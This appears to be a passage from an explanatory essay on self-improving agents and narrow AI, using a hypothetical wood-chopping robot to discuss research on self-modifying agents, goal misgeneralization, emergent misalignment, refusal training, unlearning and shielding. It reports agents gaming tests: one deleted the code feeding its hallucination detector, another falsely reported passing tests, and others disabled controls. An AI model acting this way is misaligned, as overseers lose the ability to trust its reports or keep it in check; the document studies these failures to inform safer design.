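People had written the part of this system that turned test results into instructions for the next change, and the agents couldn't edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that part editable. In one task, the agents wrote reward functions, the scoring rules that train a learner, for a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on rewards for walking forward, then had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly scored 0.348. The improved agents' rewards scored 0.372, because they almost always taught the robot to jump instead of just standing tall. So a self-improving program was writing another learner's objective,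 which the chopping robot's designer had hoped to leave alone.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents also learned by comparing their own failures on different tasks and by studying how agents from other branches of the archive had handled the same task. This produced the largest gain of all, with a fairly small open model.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried the same approach on an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², tested 99 rewrites in eight days and kept seven. On four outside tests, the final agent matched or beat one that people had developed over two years. But the human-built agent wrote all the rewrites in that run, and it never changed. When one of the improved agents took over the rewriting, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show that it was better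 at rewriting.

| System | Test | Before | After | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | Model, test, rules of the archive |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (programming in several languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% | The same |
| Hyperagents | Rewards for a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | Model, test, choice of parents |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% | Model, test, rules for choosing what to compare |
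| AIDE² | Average grade on hidden data | 0.703 | 0.778 | Models, test, budget, the agent that wrote the changes |

These are big gains from changing only the code around a model. But people controlled the test in every case, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they haven't shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Some newer systems can change more. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools during a job. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) introduces a system that can also change its evaluator, though a new evaluator must first pass a check against an outside standard.

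### When the agent can reach the test

A fixed test isn't much protection if the agent can change what the test measures. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found this when they asked their system to fix a fault in its own model. The fault was that in long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and result instead of running anything. In one case it reported that all the software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

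To detect invented tool output, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was inventing a tool's output. One version of the agent legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2, partly by removing invented results from the text. Another scored 2 after only two modifications, but the fault was still there. It had deleted the code that recorded the markers, although it had been told not to change the markers, so the detector had nothing to find.

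The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when it wasn't hidden. But the markers were in code that the agents could edit. A chopping robot that could edit the yard camera's software would have the same opportunity, and the designer might see only a very good score.

Longer optimization can make gaming more common. Zhao and colleagues found that when agents repeatedly revised programs to make them faster or better, the share of runs with a higher visible score but no real gain rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. In AIDE², by contrast, gaming fell from 55% to 32% on a type of task that played no part in choosing the rewrites. The human-built agent gamed 39% of the time. Srikanth and colleagues kept a rewrite only if it did better on data that the working agent never saw. Although they didn't select for honesty,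 this rule probably helped, since a trick that works only on the visible data wouldn't improve the result on the hidden data.

### Narrow problems that feed back

A system can contribute to its own improvement without editing itself at all. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. People give it one narrow problem at a time. One of these was to find a better way of dividing up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve's solution made that operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. (The difference suggests that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time.)

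A system that runs on Gemini sped up the training of Gemini, although its task was ordinary engineering. This happened only because Google's engineers used the system's result. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each feedback cycle took months.

The chopping robot could be part of a similar loop. Suppose its designer locks every file on it but lets the manufacturer collect its records, and the manufacturer trains next year's model on them. The robot has kept to its task and has not changed its own program, but its work has helped produce a better successor. A rule against self-modification would not prevent this. The designer would have to withhold the records from the manufacturer or refuse the new model.

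### How complicated may the learner become?

Even if every change passes a sound test, the changes together can leave a system unable to learn reliably. Wang, Dorchen and Jin work out when this happens using *capacity*, a measure of how many different patterns a set of models can fit. For yes-or-no predictions, a standard measure is the largest number of examples for which the models can match every possible pattern of answers.

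Suppose the robot predicts from a log's thickness whether one blow will split it. If its rule is a single cut-off, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, it can match any results for two logs of different thickness. It can't for three, because no single cut-off gives "yes" for a thin log, "no" for a medium one and "yes" for a thick one. The capacity is therefore 2. If the robot instead uses the sign of a polynomial of degree d, it can match any results for d + 1 logs of different thickness.

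If the robot can now raise the degree by one whenever that improves its fit to past logs, each change looks like progress. By degree 19, it can fit its records of 20 logs perfectly, even if the results were coin tosses, so the perfect fit is no evidence that it can predict the result for the 21st log.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system keeps its general guarantee that it can learn if and only if the whole set of models it could reach by changing itself has a fixed limit on its capacity. Limiting each model separately isn't enough. For example, a robot might only ever use a single cut-off, but if it can keep inventing new measurements to apply the cut-off to, it may eventually find one that fits any set of results.

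They also propose a rule with two conditions:

accept a change only if: (old error − new error on separate data) ≥ margin, and new capacity ≤ cap

The cap depends on how much data the system has. In the example, a robot with records of only 20 logs would have to stop well before degree 19.

The theorem assumes that examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. This assumption fails when the logs freeze in January. The theorem also deals with only one kind of change at a time. Its guarantee covers every possible source of data, so learning may still succeed in a particular case without it. Large neural networks often predict well even when guarantees of this kind are too weak to be useful. The theorem is still a good argument for limiting the tuner to its three numbers. But a cap on capacity doesn't keep a robot to its task, because a rule that takes it outside the task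 can be very simple, such as "use the hydraulic splitter for thick logs".

### Can any test catch every bad change?

An ideal test would accept every real improvement and reject everything else. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic test that always finishes with an answer can do this in the fully general case, where the system and its proposed replacement can be any programs and run for any length of time.

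To see why, suppose somebody has built a perfect test, and the current robot can't do the job. We can write a new program that contains a copy of the test and runs it on itself. If the test accepts the program, it does the job badly. If the test rejects it, it does the job well. The test is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

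Adding randomness to the test doesn't restore the guarantee. Hiding the test makes it harder to write a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. A test can easily meet half of the guarantee, keeping out every bad change by rejecting everything or letting in every good one by accepting everything. The Gödel machine's proof requirement is a more useful one-sided test. If the machine's axioms are true, it accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many others.

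The argument fails if programs have to finish within a time limit. The test can then run a fixed number of candidates, one after another, and compare their scores. A candidate that tries to run the whole test inside itself runs out of time and scores zero. Bounded testing can therefore find an improvement whenever the candidates include one, and never accept a false one, but only as measured by its own score. The test won't detect anything important that the time limit hides.

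The theorem doesn't cover tests that consult a person. Weston and Foerster argue for keeping people involved at every step of AI research, partly so that people can steer it. But if a chopping robot asks its designer to approve every change, it makes the suggestions the designer wanted to avoid.

### How the score can rise while the robot gets worse

Moser and colleagues also show how a series of approved changes can do harm without any cheating. Suppose there are ten kinds of log, and the test allows one minute for each. (These figures are invented.) The robot can split all ten, but takes two minutes over each, so it scores 0. An update makes it quick with birch but unable to split elm. Its measured score goes up from 0 to 1, and the test approves the update. The next one makes it quick with pine and useless with oak. After i updates of this kind:

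measured score = i

true score = 10 − i

| Updates | Kinds split within a minute | Kinds it can split at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Five updates in a row have passed the test, but the robot can now split only half of what it could split before. The test did not detect the loss because it never counted slow successes. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the test periodically with a longer time limit. In this example, a two-minute limit would reveal the loss after the first update.

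Luck can also raise the score. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing a test and the robot tries 100 such changes, at least one will almost certainly pass. The problem is worse if the robot reuses the same test and bases its next changes on the results, because it gradually learns that test's quirks.

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly adjust a program that predicts which trees grow on a piece of land. With existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. With their own method, REUSE, all the accepted changes were real improvements, and the final program was almost exactly as good as the best one produced with the existing methods.

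REUSE gives the model only a pass or fail result for each change, not a score. It also requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. With eight candidates in each round and an overall error limit of 5%, its formula gives each useless candidate at most a 1 in 640 chance of passing in the first round. By the tenth round, if two changes have already passed, the limit is about 1 in 490 million. The system therefore becomes less and less able to confirm small but real improvements. That is a drawback for an AI company, but it might suit the chopping robot's designer, because the robot would gradually stop changing.

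### From the laboratory to the yard

General-purpose models now do a substantial part of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

This tells us little about a log splitter, because AI research suits automatic improvement unusually well. The thing to improve is code, the models are good at writing code, and a computer can test many versions at once. People have also asked the models to do this work and given them the machines for it. A chopping robot gets 50 results an hour. Suppose its old swing splits 70% of logs at the first blow and a new one splits 72% (invented figures). To show by the usual statistical standards that the new swing is better, the robot would need to try each on about 8,000 logs, which would take 40 days in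 all. A simulator or a fleet of robots could shorten this, but the designer would have to provide one.

If the robot runs on a general-purpose model, improvements made in the laboratory are more likely to reach it through a software update. The update may give the robot methods it didn't have before, even though the robot has never changed its own code. The designer can decline the update, or first test it on a pile of logs that includes some elm.

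## Does training on one task give a machine with only that task?

A general-purpose model may know about hydraulic splitters before it sees a log, so the chopping robot's designer might prefer a machine that knows only chopping. The designer can either train a network from scratch on that single task or narrow a general-purpose model. Training from scratch keeps out unrelated knowledge, but the robot may still learn the wrong goal. Narrowing starts with a machine that can do far more than chop, and much of what it knows may survive.

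### The agent that ran past the coin

A network trained only on camera images of logs, with points for splitting them, has no words and no information about other tools, so it can't recommend a log splitter. But it may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the points during training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

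This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Unlike specification gaming, it can happen even when the objective is correct, as it was in CoinRun.

An agent can also pick up the coin by accident, which makes the failure easy to miss. A later paper on the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for the baseline agent. The small difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

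We can see why training doesn't correct the mistake by comparing the scores for the two goals. If the coin is always at the far right, "get the coin" and "go right" both earn 10 points a level, and no amount of practice will separate them. Now suppose that 2% of training levels have the coin somewhere else, and that an agent running right touches it by accident in about 55% of those. Compared with an agent that always gets the coin, it loses:

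0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points a level

That is less than 1% of the reward, but Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

So the repair takes little effort, provided that someone knows what to vary. The CoinRun agent had practised on a huge variety of levels, but this didn't help because the coin was in the same place in all of them. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. In mazes containing a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nobody had told it whether the colour or the shape mattered, and it had no way to tell from the training mazes.

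The chopping robot could make the same mistake. Suppose the reward learner practises in a shed where the only thing on the block is a log. "Split logs" and "hit whatever is on the block" then earn the same score, and the robot's behaviour differs between them only when somebody puts something else there, such as a lunchbox. If 2% were enough here too, the designer would need to put something other than a log on the block in eight of the robot's 400 daily attempts, and reward it for not swinging. There is no reason to expect exactly the same figure, and a lunchbox is only one of many things the designer would have to think of.

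An agent can also learn to treat a useful step as a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. When they put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for before opening the remaining chests. Similarly, a robot trained only with blunt axes might keep sharpening an axe that is already sharp.

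### Some narrow skills need broad practice

Training on one task may also fail to teach that task. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave small networks five problems about strings of 64 ones and zeros. In each of the four easy problems, the network had to determine whether a particular group of four positions contained an odd number of ones. In the hard problem, it had to do the same for all 16 positions in the four groups together.

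Of the 40 networks that practised all five problems, 27 solved the hard one within two billion examples, typically needing fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 that practised only the hard problem solved it.

The easy problems help because the hard one can be built from them. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, two of the counts are odd, so the total is even. A network that can already tell whether each group's count is odd or even only has to combine four answers. Without the easy problems, it has to find the right 16 positions among 64, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, compared with about 635,000 ways to choose a group of four.

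Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. Chopping wood is probably more like driving than like their task, since robots have learned to grasp and insert things from practice at those jobs alone. But a robot might learn to split knotty logs much sooner if it also practised lifting, turning and placing them, and it would then be able to stack wood as well.

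### A small lesson that spread

The second route starts with a general-purpose model, as many new robots do. Fine-tuning it on chopping should make it better at chopping, but a well-known experiment suggests that this can also change the model's other behavior.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe a result they first made public in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help with a program, and the answer was code with a security hole, without any warning or comment. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

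The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways unrelated to code. It sometimes answered harmless questions by praising Nazi ideology, giving dangerous advice or asserting that AIs should enslave humans. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

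The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the first figure for GPT-4o came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48. That is still a lot for a model that nobody had trained to say anything about dictators.

Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of them showed similar misalignment. The third comparison is the most informative because only the apparent intention differed. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the intention behind the answers as well as their content.

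Not every experiment has reproduced this result. When Nadaf trained a smaller open model on the two sets of code, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the versions trained on the educational code did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

Fine-tuning a model on good chopping could teach it habits that the designer didn't notice in the examples, though the designer needn't expect it to start praising dictators. If the demonstrations come from a woodcutter who never looks round before swinging, the model might learn to skip only that check, or it might also become careless about fences and parked cars. The wider carelessness is a guess, since the experiments involved models that write text, but it would be the same kind of error.

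### Why doesn't the lesson stay put?

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why training on a narrow task changes other behaviour. The first is that a model treats its training data as evidence about who is speaking. Bad code from a competent programmer suggests a bad character, and that inferred character would then affect everything the model writes. The second is that the changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour by accident.

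Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how it represented the speaker. This difference was much the same across four unrelated topics, and it existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

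Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking that pattern of activity. The block reduced the share of misaligned answers to other questions from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the pattern to a model without the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that training on bad advice affects other answers through something the model already has. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the block also stopped that model from learning the narrow behaviour.

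Such characters may come partly from fiction. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant features of four open models to web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the training data seems to matter as well as the subject.

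*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a lesson also spreads more when the model learns it in a role close to its usual one. The researchers first trained a model to answer more as it would by default while playing a competitor. When they then taught it to game its reward in that role, a measure of how far the habit stayed confined to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

Another, simpler reason also explains why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. "Write harmful answers" and "write harmful answers when the subject is code" fit a set of coding examples equally well. The narrow version has an extra condition, but nothing in the examples rewards the model for learning it. If the model already has something like a setting for a malicious speaker, turning that up improves its fit to every example.

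### Making a lesson stay narrow

If that is right, the remedy is to give the model examples in which the condition matters. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared this approach with several others. They trained a small open model on harmful advice and checked whether it learned the narrow lesson without the broad one. These are the results for bad medical advice:

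| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad advice, no safeguard | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| "Evil" pattern added during training | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| 5% ordinary examples mixed in | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% specially chosen examples mixed in | 1.5% | 52.4% |

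A narrow lesson would give a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second. Bad medical advice is a convenient test of whether a lesson stays confined to its task. The penalty works like the penalty on large edits in the cable-plugging robot. Adding the "evil" pattern artificially during training lets the model fit the data without having to learn the pattern. Both methods reduced the spread but also weakened the lesson.

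The specially chosen examples did best overall. The researchers measured how poorly each harmless answer fitted a well-behaved model and several misaligned ones, and scored it roughly like this:

score = (misfit for misaligned models − misfit for well-behaved model) / misfit for well-behaved model

If the misfits are 1.5 and 1.0 (invented figures), the score is 0.5. A high score means that a well-behaved model would readily give the answer and a misaligned one wouldn't, so the answer shows the model where the bad lesson should stop. Using such answers reduced the spread by about 94% on average across the four subjects the researchers tested.

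The other methods could also interfere with learning the task itself. With the penalty, a model learning arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings got at most 1% of the answers right, compared with 30% or more without it. When the researchers added the "evil" pattern during reward training on mathematics, accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, instead of rising to 91%. Changing the pace of training doesn't seem to be an alternative. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports trying 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none fitted the training data as well while keeping the model better behaved elsewhere.

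Training that seems to have had only a narrow effect may also have changed the model more broadly. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. These answers went beyond bad recipes, so the training had a broad effect that appeared when the prompt mentioned fishing.

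The same thing happened with code. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation looked almost perfectly behaved until the researchers asked it to format its answers like part of a program. Then 25% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining afterwards on as many as 10,000 good examples didn't fully remove the effect either. Dubiński and colleagues still think such measures are worth using, because they reduce bad behaviour even when the cues are present. These results mean that the designer of the chopping robot should test it in conditions resembling the training data, with the same shed, block and kind of axe, as well as in new ones.

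### Teaching a model to refuse

So far the narrowness has been a matter of what a lesson does to the rest of the model. A company that wants a narrow product usually tries something more direct and has the model turn away any request outside its job. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested several ways of doing this on small open models. In one test, the model was to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarizing articles, and refuse everything else. It trained on refusing mathematics and programming, and then the researchers tried other kinds of request:

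| Method | Allowed requests refused | Refusals, kinds seen in training | Refusals, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Separate classifier | 19% | 100% | 91% |

*Circuit breakers* are a form of training that scrambles the model's internal processing of unwanted requests and leaves its processing of allowed ones unchanged. The classifier is a small extra network that uses the main model's internal activity to allow or block each request.

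Fine-tuning on refusals seems to work very well until the model gets a new kind of request. It did much better in tests with more varied examples of what to refuse, and Yunis and colleagues recommend it when such examples are available. Inside the models, they found that fine-tuning had changed only how the model processed the end of a request, while circuit breakers changed how it processed the whole request. This may explain why circuit breakers also held up better against prompts written to bypass the restrictions. However, circuit breakers were hard to tune, and small changes in the amount of training made a big difference.

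The results suggest that a designer could usually stop the chopping robot from writing poems or answering physics questions. But a remark about hydraulic splitters is about chopping wood, so the designer would need a finer boundary to block it, between carrying out an order and commenting on it. Yunis and colleagues found that fine boundaries are possible, such as allowing summaries of news but no other summaries. They didn't test a boundary between doing a job and suggesting how to do it better, which could be harder because both can come up in the same conversation.

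### Taking the knowledge out

Refusing to discuss splitters doesn't remove a robot's knowledge of them. *Unlearning* methods are meant to remove or suppress such knowledge after training, while data filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two as ways to exclude knowledge of biology that might help someone make a weapon, using circuit breakers as the main example of suppression.

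The researchers first made a list of specialist terms and used it to build two filters. The stricter one removed every document containing at least two of the terms. The other passed those documents to a second program, which judged whether they dealt with the unwanted topics. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining documents.

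On tests where a model has to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance on the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Suppression worked about as well as filtering until the researchers tried to bring the knowledge back. Further training on harmless encyclopedia text that didn't mention the dangerous topics quickly undid the circuit breakers but didn't affect the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the material the researchers had removed, over ten times as much as the suppression methods could withstand.

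Filtering has a different weakness. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it. Circuit breakers were better at preventing this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when the model was both trained further and given a helpful passage. An attempt to improve on filtering by teaching models false biology failed and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

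It would be hard to get a chopping robot to recommend a hydraulic splitter if its model's training data never mentioned them. The robot might still learn about them from a brochure left in view of its camera. It might also work out the idea from what it knows about wedges and car jacks, which the designer can't filter out without making the robot worse at understanding force. The bigger obstacle is the cost of training a new model from scratch on the filtered data. Filtering is cheap, but the designer has a small budget and had planned only to fine-tune an existing model on a single graphics card.

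Unlearning, like learning, can affect more than the subject it targets. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues made models unlearn their refusals on one subject, such as cybersecurity, and found that this could also cause misalignment on unrelated subjects.

### Cutting the network down

Another way to narrow a model is to make it smaller. *Pruning* removes parts of a network that aren't needed for the intended task. *Distillation* trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's answers on that task. Either method might eliminate other abilities, since a smaller network has less room for them.

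Michaud and colleagues pruned by giving each artificial neuron a score:

importance = size of the change in error on the wanted task when the neuron is removed

The researchers removed the least important neurons first, then trained the rest a little more to repair the damage. In the networks that had learned the odd-or-even puzzles, this often failed to separate one skill from another because the two shared neurons. After the researchers pruned a network as far as they could while keeping its ability on one hard problem, it could often still recover part of its ability on a second, unrelated one.

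The researchers isolated the wanted skill more cleanly by adding a penalty before pruning. While the network trained on the wanted task, the penalty treated each neuron's connections as a group and pushed whole groups toward zero, which concentrated the skill in a few neurons. The researchers could then prune much further, and the network could no longer recover the unwanted skill.

Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model with about a billion parameters to specialise it in Python programs. Given the same amount of data, pruning the large model and training it further to repair the damage worked much better than distilling a small model or training one from scratch. But after some of this repair, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons.

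The researchers also didn't test the pruned language models on tasks other than Python, so the results show how to make a smaller specialist but don't show that it has lost its other abilities. Distillation has one advantage in principle, because the new network starts untrained and is trained only on examples of the wanted task. A chopping robot distilled from a general-purpose model would have little chance to learn about splitters, unless the larger model used one when chopping. But like any network trained from scratch, it could learn the wrong goal from a narrow set of examples.

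### "Do you know a better way?"

Suppose a neighbour asks the robot whether it knows a better way to chop wood. A robot that has never learned of one and a robot that declines to mention one may both reply that they can't help. The designer hears the same answer, but it means different things:

| How the robot became narrow | Why it doesn't suggest a splitter | What might change that |
|---|---|---|
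| Trained from nothing on chopping | It has no words and no knowledge of splitters | New training or new equipment |
| Trained on filtered data | It hasn't read about splitters | A brochure, or reasoning from related facts |
| Circuit breakers | Its processing of the subject is scrambled | Further training, even on harmless text |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | It has learned to decline | An unfamiliar kind of question, or further training |
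| Pruned | It may or may not still know | Some retraining |

Trying to bring an ability back can help show whether a robot lacks it or has only learned to refuse to use it. If the robot can discuss splitters after a few hundred steps of training that never mention them, it already knew about them, but if it has to study them at length, it probably didn't. Asking the robot is a much weaker test, because a model can learn to deny knowing something as easily as it learns to refuse.

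If the designer objects only to the robot suggesting a splitter, a robot that declines to suggest one may be enough, since an occasional lapse would produce only an unwanted remark. But if the same model controls the robot's movements, a robot that has learned to say nothing about splitters might still reach for one, unless its training covered actions too. A designer who wants the robot never to use a splitter has more reason to want a robot that can't.

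Real ignorance creates risks too, though. A robot that has never learned what a hydraulic splitter is can't recognise one as something to leave alone. It may put a log down on the ram, or treat the machine as an oddly shaped block. A safe robot also needs to know about children, dogs and power lines, even though they have nothing to do with chopping. General knowledge lets the fourth robot tell a log from a concrete cylinder, so some of it is worth keeping.

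### Are narrow agents safer?

Safety is another reason to want narrow machines. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn about *generalist* agents, which can plan and act across almost all the tasks people can do. An agent that is competent in only one area has fewer ways to evade its overseers. Michaud and colleagues similarly argue that a system needs a wide range of skills to operate independently in the world, so a collection of narrow tools might be easier to control. They add that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to understand and verify. They present these as possible benefits, not as results of their experiments.

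Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", rather than narrowness, as the main remedy. It would explain observations and answer questions instead of pursuing goals in the world, and it could also serve as a check on systems that do act. It couldn't replace a robot that has to swing an axe, but it could evaluate the robot's plans before the robot carries them out.

They also trace the danger partly to current training methods, which can leave an agent with goals that nobody specified. Making an agent narrow doesn't remove that problem. The CoinRun agent could do almost nothing except run and jump, and it still learned to pursue the wrong goal. Because it was so limited, the only consequence was a missed coin. A chopping robot with equally narrow training and an equally mistaken goal could do as much damage as its arm, axe and wheels allow.

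## What limits can be set from outside, and what do they cost?

The designer can limit what the robot's arm, axe and wheels can do. These limits, such as a steel stop on the arm, work the same way whether the robot has learned the right goal, the wrong one or none at all. Engineers put such limits on machines long before machines could learn. Most of them reduce the robot's output.

### Freezing the robot

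To freeze a robot, the designer switches off its learning procedure and makes its stored parameters read-only. A frozen tuner or reward learner won't adopt a new method during a job, though it may still use one it found before the freeze that nobody noticed. A general-purpose model can also learn from its input, so the designer would have to clear the robot's memory between jobs too.

The drawback is that a frozen robot can't adapt as the wood changes. Suppose the designer freezes the robot in June, when it splits 50 logs an hour. In January the logs are harder to split and it manages only 40, while a robot that was still learning would have recovered to 48. (The figures in this section are invented unless a source is named.) Over an eight-hour day, the frozen robot splits 64 fewer logs.

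Medicine has a lot of experience with this trade-off. Manufacturers generally lock a medical AI product once regulators have authorised it, and by June 2026 US regulators had authorised more than 1,500 such products (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). A locked model gradually loses accuracy as patients, medical practice and measuring conditions change (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). The US database of problems with medical devices doesn't capture this decline because it doesn't count as a reportable event.

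So somebody has to monitor a frozen system. Afdideh and colleagues tested a detector that compares 34 measurements from new patients with those from the original hospital. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from a different hospital and raised no false alarms. But it checks only the inputs. A January log can be as thick as a July log but harder to split, and a detector that measured only thickness would miss the difference. The designer would also need to count how many logs split.

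### Taking actions away

The designer can also remove abilities from the machine itself. The robot can't recommend a hydraulic splitter without a loudspeaker or a network connection, and it can't fetch one if it is bolted to a post. These are the most dependable limits available, because learning can't give the robot new hardware.

Other limits are numbers, such as a maximum force, a range of angles, a top speed or a boundary for the arm. They should be set in the motor controller, where the policy can't change them. Some of the coding agents in earlier tests disabled controls that kept them from finishing a job, so a speed limit in a file that the robot can edit offers little protection.

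Numerical limits can interfere with the task. The energy of a swing rises with the square of its speed, so an axe that moves 10% slower delivers 19% less energy. Some logs that used to split in one blow will then need two. The designer could compensate with a heavier axe, but it would take longer to stop.

A fixed limit also applies when it isn't needed. If the designer sets the top speed low enough to protect a child who wanders into the yard, the robot will work that slowly even when the yard is empty. A limit that applies only when needed has to respond to what is happening.

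### A second controller

*Shielding* adds a separate controller that can overrule the learned policy. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described a version for systems that learn from rewards. The shield checks each action the policy proposes against a few written safety rules. If the action could lead to a violation, the shield replaces it with a safe one. The rules are short enough for a person to check, even if the policy is a network that nobody can read.

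The chopping robot could have a shield with two rules:

1. If anyone is within 4 metres of the block, keep the axe still.
2. Keep the arm, and anything it holds, inside a marked zone around the block.

The 4 metres come from a simple calculation:

safe distance = reach of the axe + speed of the person × time needed to stop

Suppose the axe reaches 2 metres, a child runs at 4 metres a second, and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop (0.1 to notice the child and 0.4 to brake). The safe distance is then 2 + 4 × 0.5, or 4 metres. If the robot learns to swing twice as fast and its brakes are no stronger, braking takes 0.8 seconds and the safe distance becomes 2 + 4 × 0.9, or 5.6 metres. The 4-metre rule is now unsafe, although nobody has changed the shield. The designer therefore has to cap the swing speed as well, or have the shield recalculate the distance.

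| What the policy proposes | Who is nearby | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|
| The usual swing | Nobody | Allows it |
| The usual swing | A child 3 metres away | Holds the axe still |
| A new swing that needs fewer blows | Nobody | Allows it |
| Knocking down the fence outside the zone | Nobody | Blocks it |
| Hammering with the blunt end of the axe | Nobody | Allows it |
| Using a splitter that stands inside the zone | Nobody | Allows it |

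The shield blocks the two dangerous or destructive actions and allows all the harmless new methods. The designer could add a rule against the splitter, but only after thinking of it.

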